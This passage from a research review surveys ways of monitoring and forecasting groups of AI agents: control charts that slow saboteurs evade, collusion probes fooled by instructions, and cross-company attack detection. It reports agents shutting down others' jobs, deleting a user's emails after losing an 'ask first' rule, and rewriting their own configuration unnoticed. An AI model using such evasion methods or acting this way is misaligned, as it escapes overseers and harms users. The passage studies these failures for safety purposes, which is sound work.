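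Even a sudden change escapes notice if the operator misses the first alarms, because after 200 readings the window contains only the new behaviour. Helm and colleagues proved that enough saboteurs acting slowly enough can move the group by any amount up to some ceiling while keeping the alarm rate as close to normal as they like. The proof assumes that readings are independent and follow the same distribution when there is no attack, but Helm and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true of their simulations.

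They also simulated much larger networks, in which agents followed simple rules instead of using language models. In one, 100 saboteurs among 100,000 agents got the planted phrase into the memories of 57% of the others, and the chart raised fewer alarms than in matched runs without saboteurs. The attack was easier to notice in some other networks. With 50 questions in circulation instead of 500, a single saboteur reached all the other agents, but the alarm rate rose by 40% to 80% in networks of 1,000 agents or more.

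This kind of drift can happen without an attacker. If agents gradually lose the doubts attached to their conclusions, as in the AI Village, an adaptive chart's baseline will shift to include the growing overconfidence.

Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and catch every slow attack. In their experiment, however, 40 of the 50 questions had answers that never changed, and honest agents normally got nearly all of those 40 right. Checking accuracy on such questions against a fixed standard is a simple safeguard, though a saboteur could avoid it by lying only about facts that change.

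The map in step 2 uses readings from the whole run, so the published charts cannot yet be used to monitor a group while it is running. The charts also do not show which agent caused a change.

### Dividing responsibility for an extreme event

*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracing the cause of a crash or similar event after it happens. The method scores every action by every agent for its contribution to the event. Adding up the scores by agent, time step or type of action then shows where the risk came from.

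The scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory. Suppose two agents, A and B, each sell heavily in a small market. The risk is 0 if neither sells, 2 if only A does, 0 if only B does, and 10 if both do. A's sale adds 2 if we count it first and 10 if we count it after B's, so its score is the average, 6. B's sale adds 0 or 8, so its score is 4. The scores add up to the total risk of 10. In general, the score of an action $a$ is

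$$\phi(a) = \text{average over all orders of } \big[v(S \cup \{a\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $S$ is the set of actions that come before $a$ in a given order. To find $v(S)$, the researchers rerun the simulation with the actions in $S$ unchanged and all the others replaced by actions that experts consider safe. They then measure the risk at the end.

There are too many orders to try them all, so Tang and colleagues sampled 1,000 at random. In small tests with 20 actions, where they could calculate the exact scores, the estimates matched almost perfectly. The main runs averaged roughly 270 to 410 actions.

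They applied the method to three simulations: an economy with unstable inflation, a financial market with volatile prices, and a social network with polarised opinions. To check the scores, they replaced the highest-scoring actions with safe ones, reran the simulation and measured how far the risk fell. These are the percentage reductions after replacing ten actions by agents running on DeepSeek-V3.2:

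| Simulation | Random choice | Chosen by a language model (better of two methods) | AgentTracer, an earlier method | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 10.5 | −3.2 | −0.6 | 32.5 |
| Market | 8.4 | 2.0 | 40.7 | 56.5 |
| Social network | 2.6 | 3.1 | 10.6 | 11.6 |

Across five language models, with three or ten actions replaced, Shapley values gave the largest reduction in risk in 24 of 30 comparisons. One of these 24 results may be a copying error, since the market results for replacing three actions are identical for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku under all five methods. AgentTracer did better in the other six comparisons. In the economy run by Qwen-Plus agents, replacing the three highest-scoring actions increased the risk by 32%, though the other methods did worse.

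A more serious limitation is that the agents do not react to the changed events. If A's sale led B to sell, the rerun without A's sale still includes B's. The method then attributes the effect of B's sale to B alone and misses A's part in causing it. The check has the same flaw because it uses the same kind of rerun. It shows which recorded actions affected the outcome, but not which agent prompted the others to act. Letting the agents respond afresh would show this, but would require many more calls to the language models.

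Tang and colleagues also conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events. They measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents contribute equally and rises as contributions become concentrated in a few. It averaged 0.46 to 0.61 in the economy, 0.43 to 0.51 in the market and 0.33 to 0.40 in the social network. But the same formula would give about 0.37 for ten agents and 0.39 for twenty if the agents' scores were random draws from a bell curve centred on zero. The evidence of concentration is therefore reasonable for the economy but absent for the social network.

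The method also requires rerunning the system many times, so it cannot be used on agents acting on the real internet. An operator may still be able to catch a problem with such agents before it becomes an extreme event.

### Early warning in a real crowd

*BEHAVE* (2026), by the BEHAVE Collective Dynamics Lab, tested an early-warning index on recordings of 13 runs in which groups of about 170 to 179 people passed through a bottleneck. The index combined several measures of collective movement and used only past data. Its normal range came from periods of free flow in the other runs. The index raised an alarm after three consecutive readings beyond its threshold.

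The alarm came before the drop in flow in 12 of the 13 runs, with a median lead of 7.2 seconds. It came about 3 seconds before an alarm based on crowd density. But an alarm based on a fall in average speed had the same median time, 4.8 seconds after the first person entered the area. Flow dropped in every run, so these results can't show how often the index would raise a false alarm.

*BEHAVE* reports a similar result in a second set of 24 runs. The researchers fitted a model of how people influence their neighbours' speeds and used it to calculate how close the crowd was to instability. Lower stability was associated with a later fall in flow, but so was a higher correlation between successive readings, a classical warning sign that requires no such model. Systems near a tipping point often recover slowly from disturbances, which makes successive readings more alike. After the researchers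 accounted for this correlation and two other simple measures, the evidence that the stability measure added anything was borderline ($p=0.08$).

A new indicator for groups of agents is worthwhile only if it gives an earlier or more reliable warning than simple ones do. For example, when Anthropic's agents flooded their shared job queue, a count of rejected requests would have revealed the problem.

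People in a bottleneck also differ from learning agents in that their reactions probably change little during a short experiment, so a threshold from one run can work in the next. Learning agents may change how the warning sign relates to the harm, and those that know about the indicator may learn to avoid triggering it.

### Probing agents for signs of collusion

Developers with access to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, can search them for signs of coordination. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, ran a probe on each agent and combined the scores into a test for the whole group. The best way to combine the scores depends on how many agents are colluding, which is unknown during monitoring. Taking the highest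 score works best when a few agents stand out strongly, while adding the scores works better when many agents show a weak signal.

Probes trained on committee discussions also detected collusion in a blackjack game in which agents passed hidden signals in public messages. The best method for each of four models had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a random colluding case scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance. Claude Sonnet, which read the transcripts and had examples from the committee task, caught only 11 of 20 colluding groups.

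However, the colluders in these tests had received instructions to collude and the honest agents had not. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, added agents that received the same instructions but refused. The published type of probe could not distinguish them from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman then trained one probe with refusers among its negative examples, and another on agents that had all received the same prompt and chosen freely whether to join:

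| Test | Probe trained with refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers (AUROC) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instructions removed from the model's input (AUROC) | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Attempts caught before the vote, with 1% false alarms | 86% | 45% |

The first probe had mostly learned to recognise the instructions. The second picked up some signal of the decision itself, but missed more than half of the attempts. Removing the instructions also gave both probes unfamiliar input, which may explain part of the drop in their scores.

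A probe that detects a collusive goal can still be useful if the operator can't see where the goal came from. Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal into some agents' weights and left it out of every prompt. The first probe distinguished these agents from honestly trained ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995), but at its original alarm threshold it also flagged 21% of the honestly trained groups.

Results on collusion that nobody requested are weaker. Rose and colleagues report partial transfer to such cases, including an environment where agents openly said they were coordinating in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes. On a different set of episodes, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance, while a classifier that only counted words scored 0.89 because the agents discussed their collusion openly. A monitor should therefore use both text and activations.

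Many group failures involve no collusive goal, so a collusion probe would not detect them. For example, nine identical agents may crowd one server, or a program may go untested because each agent leaves the testing to the others. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more exploratory approach. A language model groups internal features that respond to similar situations, and researchers use correlations between these groups and behaviour to form hypotheses, which they must still test by experiment. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that explaining why one agent chose one action does not explain why a long sequence of actions failed.

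### When the agents have different owners

All these methods become harder to use when no one controls the whole group. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems run by one organisation, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single organisation can keep complete logs and question every agent. When agents interact across organisations, each owner normally sees only its own logs and can't inspect the others' models. It can then use probes only on its own agents, and not even on those if they run on a closed model.

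Reid and colleagues describe how malicious instructions could spread from a public site such as Moltbook through agents in many companies. Each company would see only a small anomaly, such as one unexpected request. Suppose 100 companies each see an average of one odd request a day, and an attack adds one more to each. A company that sees two has no reason to worry, since it sees two or more on about a quarter of ordinary days. But the combined count rises from about 100 to 200, and it normally varies by only about 10. Companies could therefore detect an attack by sharing daily counts, without sharing full logs.

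A count does not show where the attack started. Reid and colleagues suggest tracing the source with taint tracing, which labels each piece of data with its origin and passes the label on at every handoff. They also recommend restricting agents to monitored channels. Both measures require cooperation, and a trail of labels ends at the first organisation that fails to pass them on. With language models, it is also often unclear which inputs influenced an answer. If an agent labels its answer with every source it read, then after several handoffs most messages may carry too many labels to identify a cause.

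Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, warn that an attacker can divide a harmful task among agents that each follow their own safety rules, so that monitoring each agent separately fails to detect it. They also point out that a filter that paraphrases messages may break up hidden signals but can remove context that the receiving agent needs. Adding such a filter changes how the group behaves, so the operator needs a new baseline.

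## Attempts to forecast emergent behaviour before deployment

A forecaster has to predict what a group of agents will do before it runs, precisely enough that the outcome could prove the forecast wrong. Monitoring, by contrast, detects a change only after it has begun. Some forecasting methods extrapolate from early training, some try out a policy in a simulated world, and some rely on experts to list what could go wrong.

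### Why learning can stall and then jump

In hide-and-seek, a forecaster who extrapolated from the long plateau before box surfing would have predicted nothing new. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, offer a theory of why such plateaus end suddenly. They extended singular learning theory, which describes how a learner trades accuracy against simplicity, to reinforcement learning. Their idealised learner weighs all possible policies at once. After $n$ episodes, it favours those with the lowest value of

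$$F_n = nG + \lambda \log n$$

Here $G$ is the policy's regret and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, which measures the policy's complexity. The coefficient is low if many small changes to the network's weights leave the regret almost unchanged.

At first the complexity term counts heavily, so a simple policy can win despite its higher regret. But $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, and eventually regret decides. If the simple policy has $\delta G$ more regret and $\delta\lambda$ less complexity than a better one, the learner switches at the point where

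$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}$$

Suppose the complexities are 30 and 130. The switch comes after about 9,100 episodes if the regrets differ by 0.1, and after about 117,000 if they differ by 0.01. A flaw that reduces reward only slightly can therefore last a long time, even if people would consider it serious. Elliott and colleagues suggest that this is one way an agent can finish training with the wrong goal.

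They predicted that during ordinary training, regret should fall in sudden steps and complexity should rise at each step. To test these two predictions, they trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in some episodes and could be anywhere in the others. The mouse first moved up or left at random, wherever it was. Later it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese on the way if it could, and finally it went straight to the cheese. In 25 runs with one combination of settings, the average complexity estimate rose from about 30 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 328 in the third.

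Both predictions held, but the test involved one agent in one very small world. The complexity estimate also rises during the jump, so it helps confirm a jump but doesn't give advance warning. The sequence of stages varied too. Elliott and colleagues tried twelve combinations of settings, varying how often the cheese was in the corner and how much the agent valued delayed rewards. The middle stage never appeared under two combinations, and some runs under a third combination skipped it. A forecast based on the mouse's behaviour under one combination could therefore include a stage that never appears under another.

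Extending the theory to groups of agents would be difficult. It assumes that the best policy almost always earns the best possible return, an assumption that usually fails if other agents act at random. When the other agents learn, the regret function changes during training. The jumps in hide-and-seek came largely from opponents' new tactics, which this theory does not cover. Even for a single agent, it is still unclear how the idealised learner relates to ordinary gradient training.

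### When training follows a straight line

Language models seem to offer an easier case. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. They split the change in each weight matrix, $\Delta W$, into a sum of simple components:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\mathsf T}$$

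Each component has two lists of numbers, $u_i$ and $v_i$, and a strength $\sigma_i$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, one component takes about 8,200 numbers, compared with 16.8 million for the whole matrix. Cai and colleagues rescaled the strongest component to the size of the full change and added only that component to the original model. This recovered about 99% of the trained model's reasoning performance on average.

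This component also moved along a nearly straight path during training. They predicted its later state from early checkpoints with an average error below 5%. Extrapolating this way made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96% of the final performance. Neither pattern appeared when they trained the same models on worked examples or on another model's outputs.

These are real forecasts with measured errors, which makes them unusual. However, they predict scores on reasoning tests that the researchers chose in advance. The models also trained on problems that do not adapt to them, so the straight path might not hold when models train against other learners.

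A straight path through the weights can produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose the log-odds of some habit start at −10 and rise by 0.1 per training step. The habit's probability stays below 1% for the first 54 steps, reaches 50% at step 100 and reaches 99% by step 146. A tester who only counts how often the habit occurs would see almost nothing for over a third of those 146 steps. A tester who tracked the log-odds could forecast the rise by step 20, but would have to know which habit to track. Trait Selection Decomposition has the same limitation, because someone has to name a trait before measuring the pressures on it.

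Researchers could test the method on Højmark and colleagues' saved checkpoints of o3 by measuring how strongly the early checkpoints side with the grader, extrapolating, and comparing the forecast with measurements of the late checkpoints. An accurate forecast would extend the method from reasoning scores to a trait that developers worry about.

### Rehearsing a policy in a learned world

Developers can also test a policy in a learned world model before releasing it. They start the policy in many simulated situations, use the model to predict the consequences of the policy's actions, and count the failures. Simulated crashes don't hurt anyone, and the developers can include situations that rarely occur in recordings.

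*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 163 works and sets two conditions for treating a test of a policy in a world model as evidence. The simulated conditions must cover those in which the policy will operate, and the model must be sufficiently independent of the policy. Independence matters because a policy can exploit flaws in the model, as Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent did. That agent would have scored highly if tested in the same model.

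The review also traces how a prediction error becomes an unsafe decision. In its example, a robot approaches an obstacle hidden from view. The model loses track of the obstacle and predicts a clear path, so the robot drives on. A model trained to predict reward may even discard such information by design if it matters for safety but not for reward.

In *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in the models' predictions. They had six models generate driving or robot scenes and developed criteria for classifying the faults, which they call pathologies. Inspecting scenes can catch visible faults, but as *Towards Safe World Models* points out, a realistic picture can conceal errors of cause and effect.

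*From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 works, traces many of these faults to the fact that most generative world models sample from the visual patterns in their training data rather than solve equations of motion. Objects can therefore appear or vanish without cause, and the same action can have different effects at different times. Of 163 implemented systems, only 6 let a tester query the state of objects or physical parameters during a run. With the others, a tester may have to judge from the picture whether two cars touched. Long runs are also hard to reproduce, which makes it difficult to repeat a rehearsal with one thing changed.

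Even with better physics, a model trained on recordings can miss how other agents will react to a new system. Suppose pedestrians in the recordings step in front of a car at 5% of crossings, because drivers do not always stop. A new driverless car always stops for them. In simulation, it stops on average once in every 20 crossings. After release, pedestrians learn that they can safely step out and start doing so at half the crossings, so the car stops ten times in every 20. The model described the earlier behaviour correctly, but the recordings could not have included pedestrians' response to the new car.

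Developers can reduce this problem by using a model that takes every agent's actions as input and by letting the simulated pedestrians learn too. This approach relies on those pedestrians learning as real ones would.

The best way to check a forecast is to compare simulated outcomes with real ones, as Kieto did for a battle game in which imagined reward poorly predicted real wins. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls for studies of how well multi-agent tests match real deployments.

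*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) suggests a cheaper substitute for real-world tests, which is to train agents in a crude simulator and treat a more accurate one as reality. For POET's walkers, changing some physical constants of the obstacle courses might be enough. This would test whether a policy copes with unfamiliar physics, but not how people or other agents would react to the policy.

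### What the risk taxonomies foresaw

Experts can identify a danger before anyone has data on it. In February 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* sorted failures by the agents' goals into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals miss outcomes that would be better for all of them; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they should compete. The report adds seven risk factors, such as private information and feedback loops, and illustrates them with 13 case studies. Some of these cases, including German petrol prices and the 2010 "flash crash" on the stock market, had happened years earlier, so they show that the categories fit known failures but not that the categories can predict new ones.

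For one case study, the researchers ran a new experiment. They trained one driving model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experiment shows that incompatible conventions can cause failures, but it does not show how often such incompatibility would arise by itself, because the researchers built it in.

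Several later findings match risks on the list:

| Risk named in February 2025 | Later example | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Similar agents failing together | Nine identical agents chose the same server (Ezaki and colleagues) | Controlled experiment |
| Conflict over shared resources | Agents shut down other users' jobs (Paliskara and colleagues) | Controlled experiment |
| Falsehoods spreading through a network | A planted phrase reached 57% of the other agents' memories (Helm and colleagues) | Simulation |
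| Attacks on vulnerable agents | Agents on Moltbook tried to steal access keys | Observation, with unknown human influence |

These matches are weak evidence of foresight. The taxonomy included no probabilities or dates, and its categories are broad enough to fit most group failures. Researchers may also have looked for these problems because experts had named them.

The report's statements about more capable models are easier to check. It said miscoordination would probably fade as models became better at communicating and reasoning about others, and warned that conflict and collusion might get worse. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was far better than earlier models at pooling facts scattered among four agents, which fits the first statement. But in Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task, the most capable of five models had the largest drop in safety when it worked as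 a team. Anthropic's results on conflict went against the warning, because Mythos 5 agents with incompatible orders reached a truce far more often than agents running on two older models. The report hedged both statements, so a few experiments cannot refute either.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) conjecture in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear as a network of less capable agents. For example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse the trend, and a fourth assign the work and write the report. They argue that the market would favour such networks because specialised agents cost less than one very capable model, and that shared communication standards would help the networks grow.

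The paper does not test this argument about future networks. One premise is that single agents have large gaps in their abilities. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could not complete software tasks that take people more than three hours. Reid and colleagues report that agents' abilities have risen rapidly since late 2024, especially in software. If single models close their gaps quickly enough, general intelligence may appear in one of them before it appears in a network.

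Tomašev and colleagues describe three signs to watch for: a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, new partnerships keep producing new abilities, or a stable core of closely connected agents forms. An observer could measure all three, though the first needs a fair baseline, such as one agent with as much computing time as the whole network. There might be little warning, since they note that a better program for assigning tasks could very suddenly make an ordinary network generally capable.

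*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper with the same lead author, predicted that an economy of AI agents would arise by accident and be permeable, meaning that trouble inside it could spill over into the human economy. Insulating it would require many parties to act together, which is difficult. Moltbook opened about four months later on the real internet, with agents that held working access keys. That fits the prediction, but Moltbook is one site, and it is mainly a place for discussion.

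The August 2026 framework by Reid and colleagues is more cautious. They drew on published research, consulted ten people about industry practice, and prioritised risks supported by current evidence. This makes the framework's entries more credible but means it is less likely to include anything without precedent. Reid and colleagues also note that some oversight methods depend on properties that future models may not have. The framework is mainly useful for identifying who is in a position to act on each risk. After four months, it is too early to judge which risks they foresaw.

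### Can an observer keep up?

All these methods assume that the future resembles something an observer already knows. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, an open-ended system will eventually become harder to predict for any observer who stops learning. The earlier example of a point that moves one step left or right at each tick shows how much continued learning can help. An observer who stops watching at tick 100 and predicts the point's position at tick 1,000 will typically be off by about 30 steps. One who keeps watching and always predicts ten ticks ahead will typically be off by about three, however long the process runs.

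But the definition allows a learning observer's prediction errors to grow without limit. Suppose the steps get longer, so that the point moves 10 units at tick 10 and 100 units at tick 100. The process still satisfies both conditions, because later positions are harder to predict and further observation always helps. Yet even an observer who has seen every earlier position is off by 10 units at tick 10 and 100 units at tick 100. This can happen because learnability means only that more observation reduces the error on any given product, not that the remaining error stays below some bound.

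Hughes and colleagues believe that people can guide open-ended systems, provided safety research advances alongside the systems. They argue that if people can no longer understand a system's outputs, those outputs are no longer learnable, so the system is no longer open-ended for those people. On this view, keeping people informed is part of making the system useful. They suggest designing systems that explain their outputs, flag unexpected and important ones, and take human feedback on where to search next.

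This gives developers a good reason to want understandable systems, but it does not prevent anyone from running a system that people no longer understand, since it may still make money or win games. Hughes and colleagues accept that open-ended systems are "increasingly unpredictable by design", and that nobody yet knows how to direct one effectively without ending its open-endedness. They also want safety measures that adapt to new failures as they arise, which works only if the first failure of each kind is small enough to recover from.

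### Control and creativity

Ecoffet and colleagues are less confident that anyone can resolve the tension between control and creativity. A designer normally specifies what a learning system should optimise, but in an open-ended search the designer sets only the conditions and incentives under which new things appear, much as a regulator sets rules for an economy. The resulting agents may develop aims of their own, just as evolution selected for survival and reproduction but produced people who use contraception.

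Attempts to control biological systems have had mixed results. People bred wolves into friendly dogs, and breeders tamed foxes in only 30 generations. But the cane toads that people released in Australia caused great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. A likely reason is that breeders can see the trait they want and select for it in every generation, whereas releasing the toads was a single intervention in an ecosystem that kept changing. If so, control is more likely to work when an operator can measure the relevant behaviour and repeatedly select on it.

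Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest that open-ended searches may have predictable large-scale patterns even when the details are unpredictable. They propose running a search for a while, copying it, and continuing the copies with different random numbers to see how far they diverge. Some results already point to such patterns. Agents playing hide-and-seek went through the same stages in three independent runs, and agents with a compass learned to mine the beach in all 12 runs on the three largest grids.

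Repeated runs of a system can help forecast another run of the same system, but they are less useful for forecasting the first run of a new one. They can also miss uncommon outcomes. A behaviour that appears in none of 20 runs could still occur in up to about 14% of runs, at the 95% confidence level.

### Safety before deployment

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, conclude that developers should address these risks before releasing open-ended agents on a large scale. They object to certifying a system once. Let $h(A)$ be the harm done by a product $A$, and let $M_t$ be what the observer knows at time $t$. The estimated risk of a future product is then

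$$R_t(A) = \mathbb{E}[h(A) \mid M_t]$$

A certificate fails if this risk is below an agreed limit for one product but above it for a later one. Sheth and colleagues argue that earlier products are a poor guide to the dangers of later ones, because an open-ended system keeps producing things that are harder to predict.

Novelty makes harm hard to foresee only if the system is able to do harm. An observer may have no idea what a Go program will play next and still be sure that the move will hurt nobody, because the program can only place stones. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge a related point, that novelty and learnability alone do not imply a loss of alignment with human values.

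They cite reported incidents with OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents. In one, a user told an agent to ask before acting, but the agent lost this instruction when it condensed its overfull memory and began deleting the user's emails. The user could not stop it remotely. This memory loss resembles those in the AI Village. In another incident, an agent set up a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Both agents were acting alone, and neither was fully open-ended, but the cases show how a safety check can become outdated without any retraining.

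Sheth and colleagues also claim that developers cannot maximise safety, speed and novelty at the same time. As an example, they report that OpenClaw gained over 300,000 users within 60 days and its public collection grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, in which a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. Rapid growth and weak security occurred together in this case. To establish a trade-off, researchers would need to compare similar projects that grew at different speeds.

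Sheth and colleagues consider the objection that groups of agents may learn to cooperate and regulate themselves. They reply that coordination is not evidence of safety, which is right, since sellers who keep prices high also coordinate. They accept that open-ended methods make AI more robust by finding its weaknesses, but argue that the same methods can also produce failures that are harder to predict. Another objection is that safety limits may not work, or may stifle useful discoveries. They answer that they do not want to restrict all open-ended systems, and that games and art can tolerate more risk than medicine or robotics.

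Sheth and colleagues propose that developers limit how much each product may differ from the one before, which would make forecasting easier. In the example of the moving point, limiting the length of each step would stop the next-step error from growing for an observer who keeps learning. Developers would still need a measure of difference that captures what matters for safety, because a small change to a program can have large effects. Sheth and colleagues also recommend sandboxes and limits on real-world actions, which reduce how much anyone has to predict. For example, nobody has to forecast when an agent might delete emails if it is unable to delete them.
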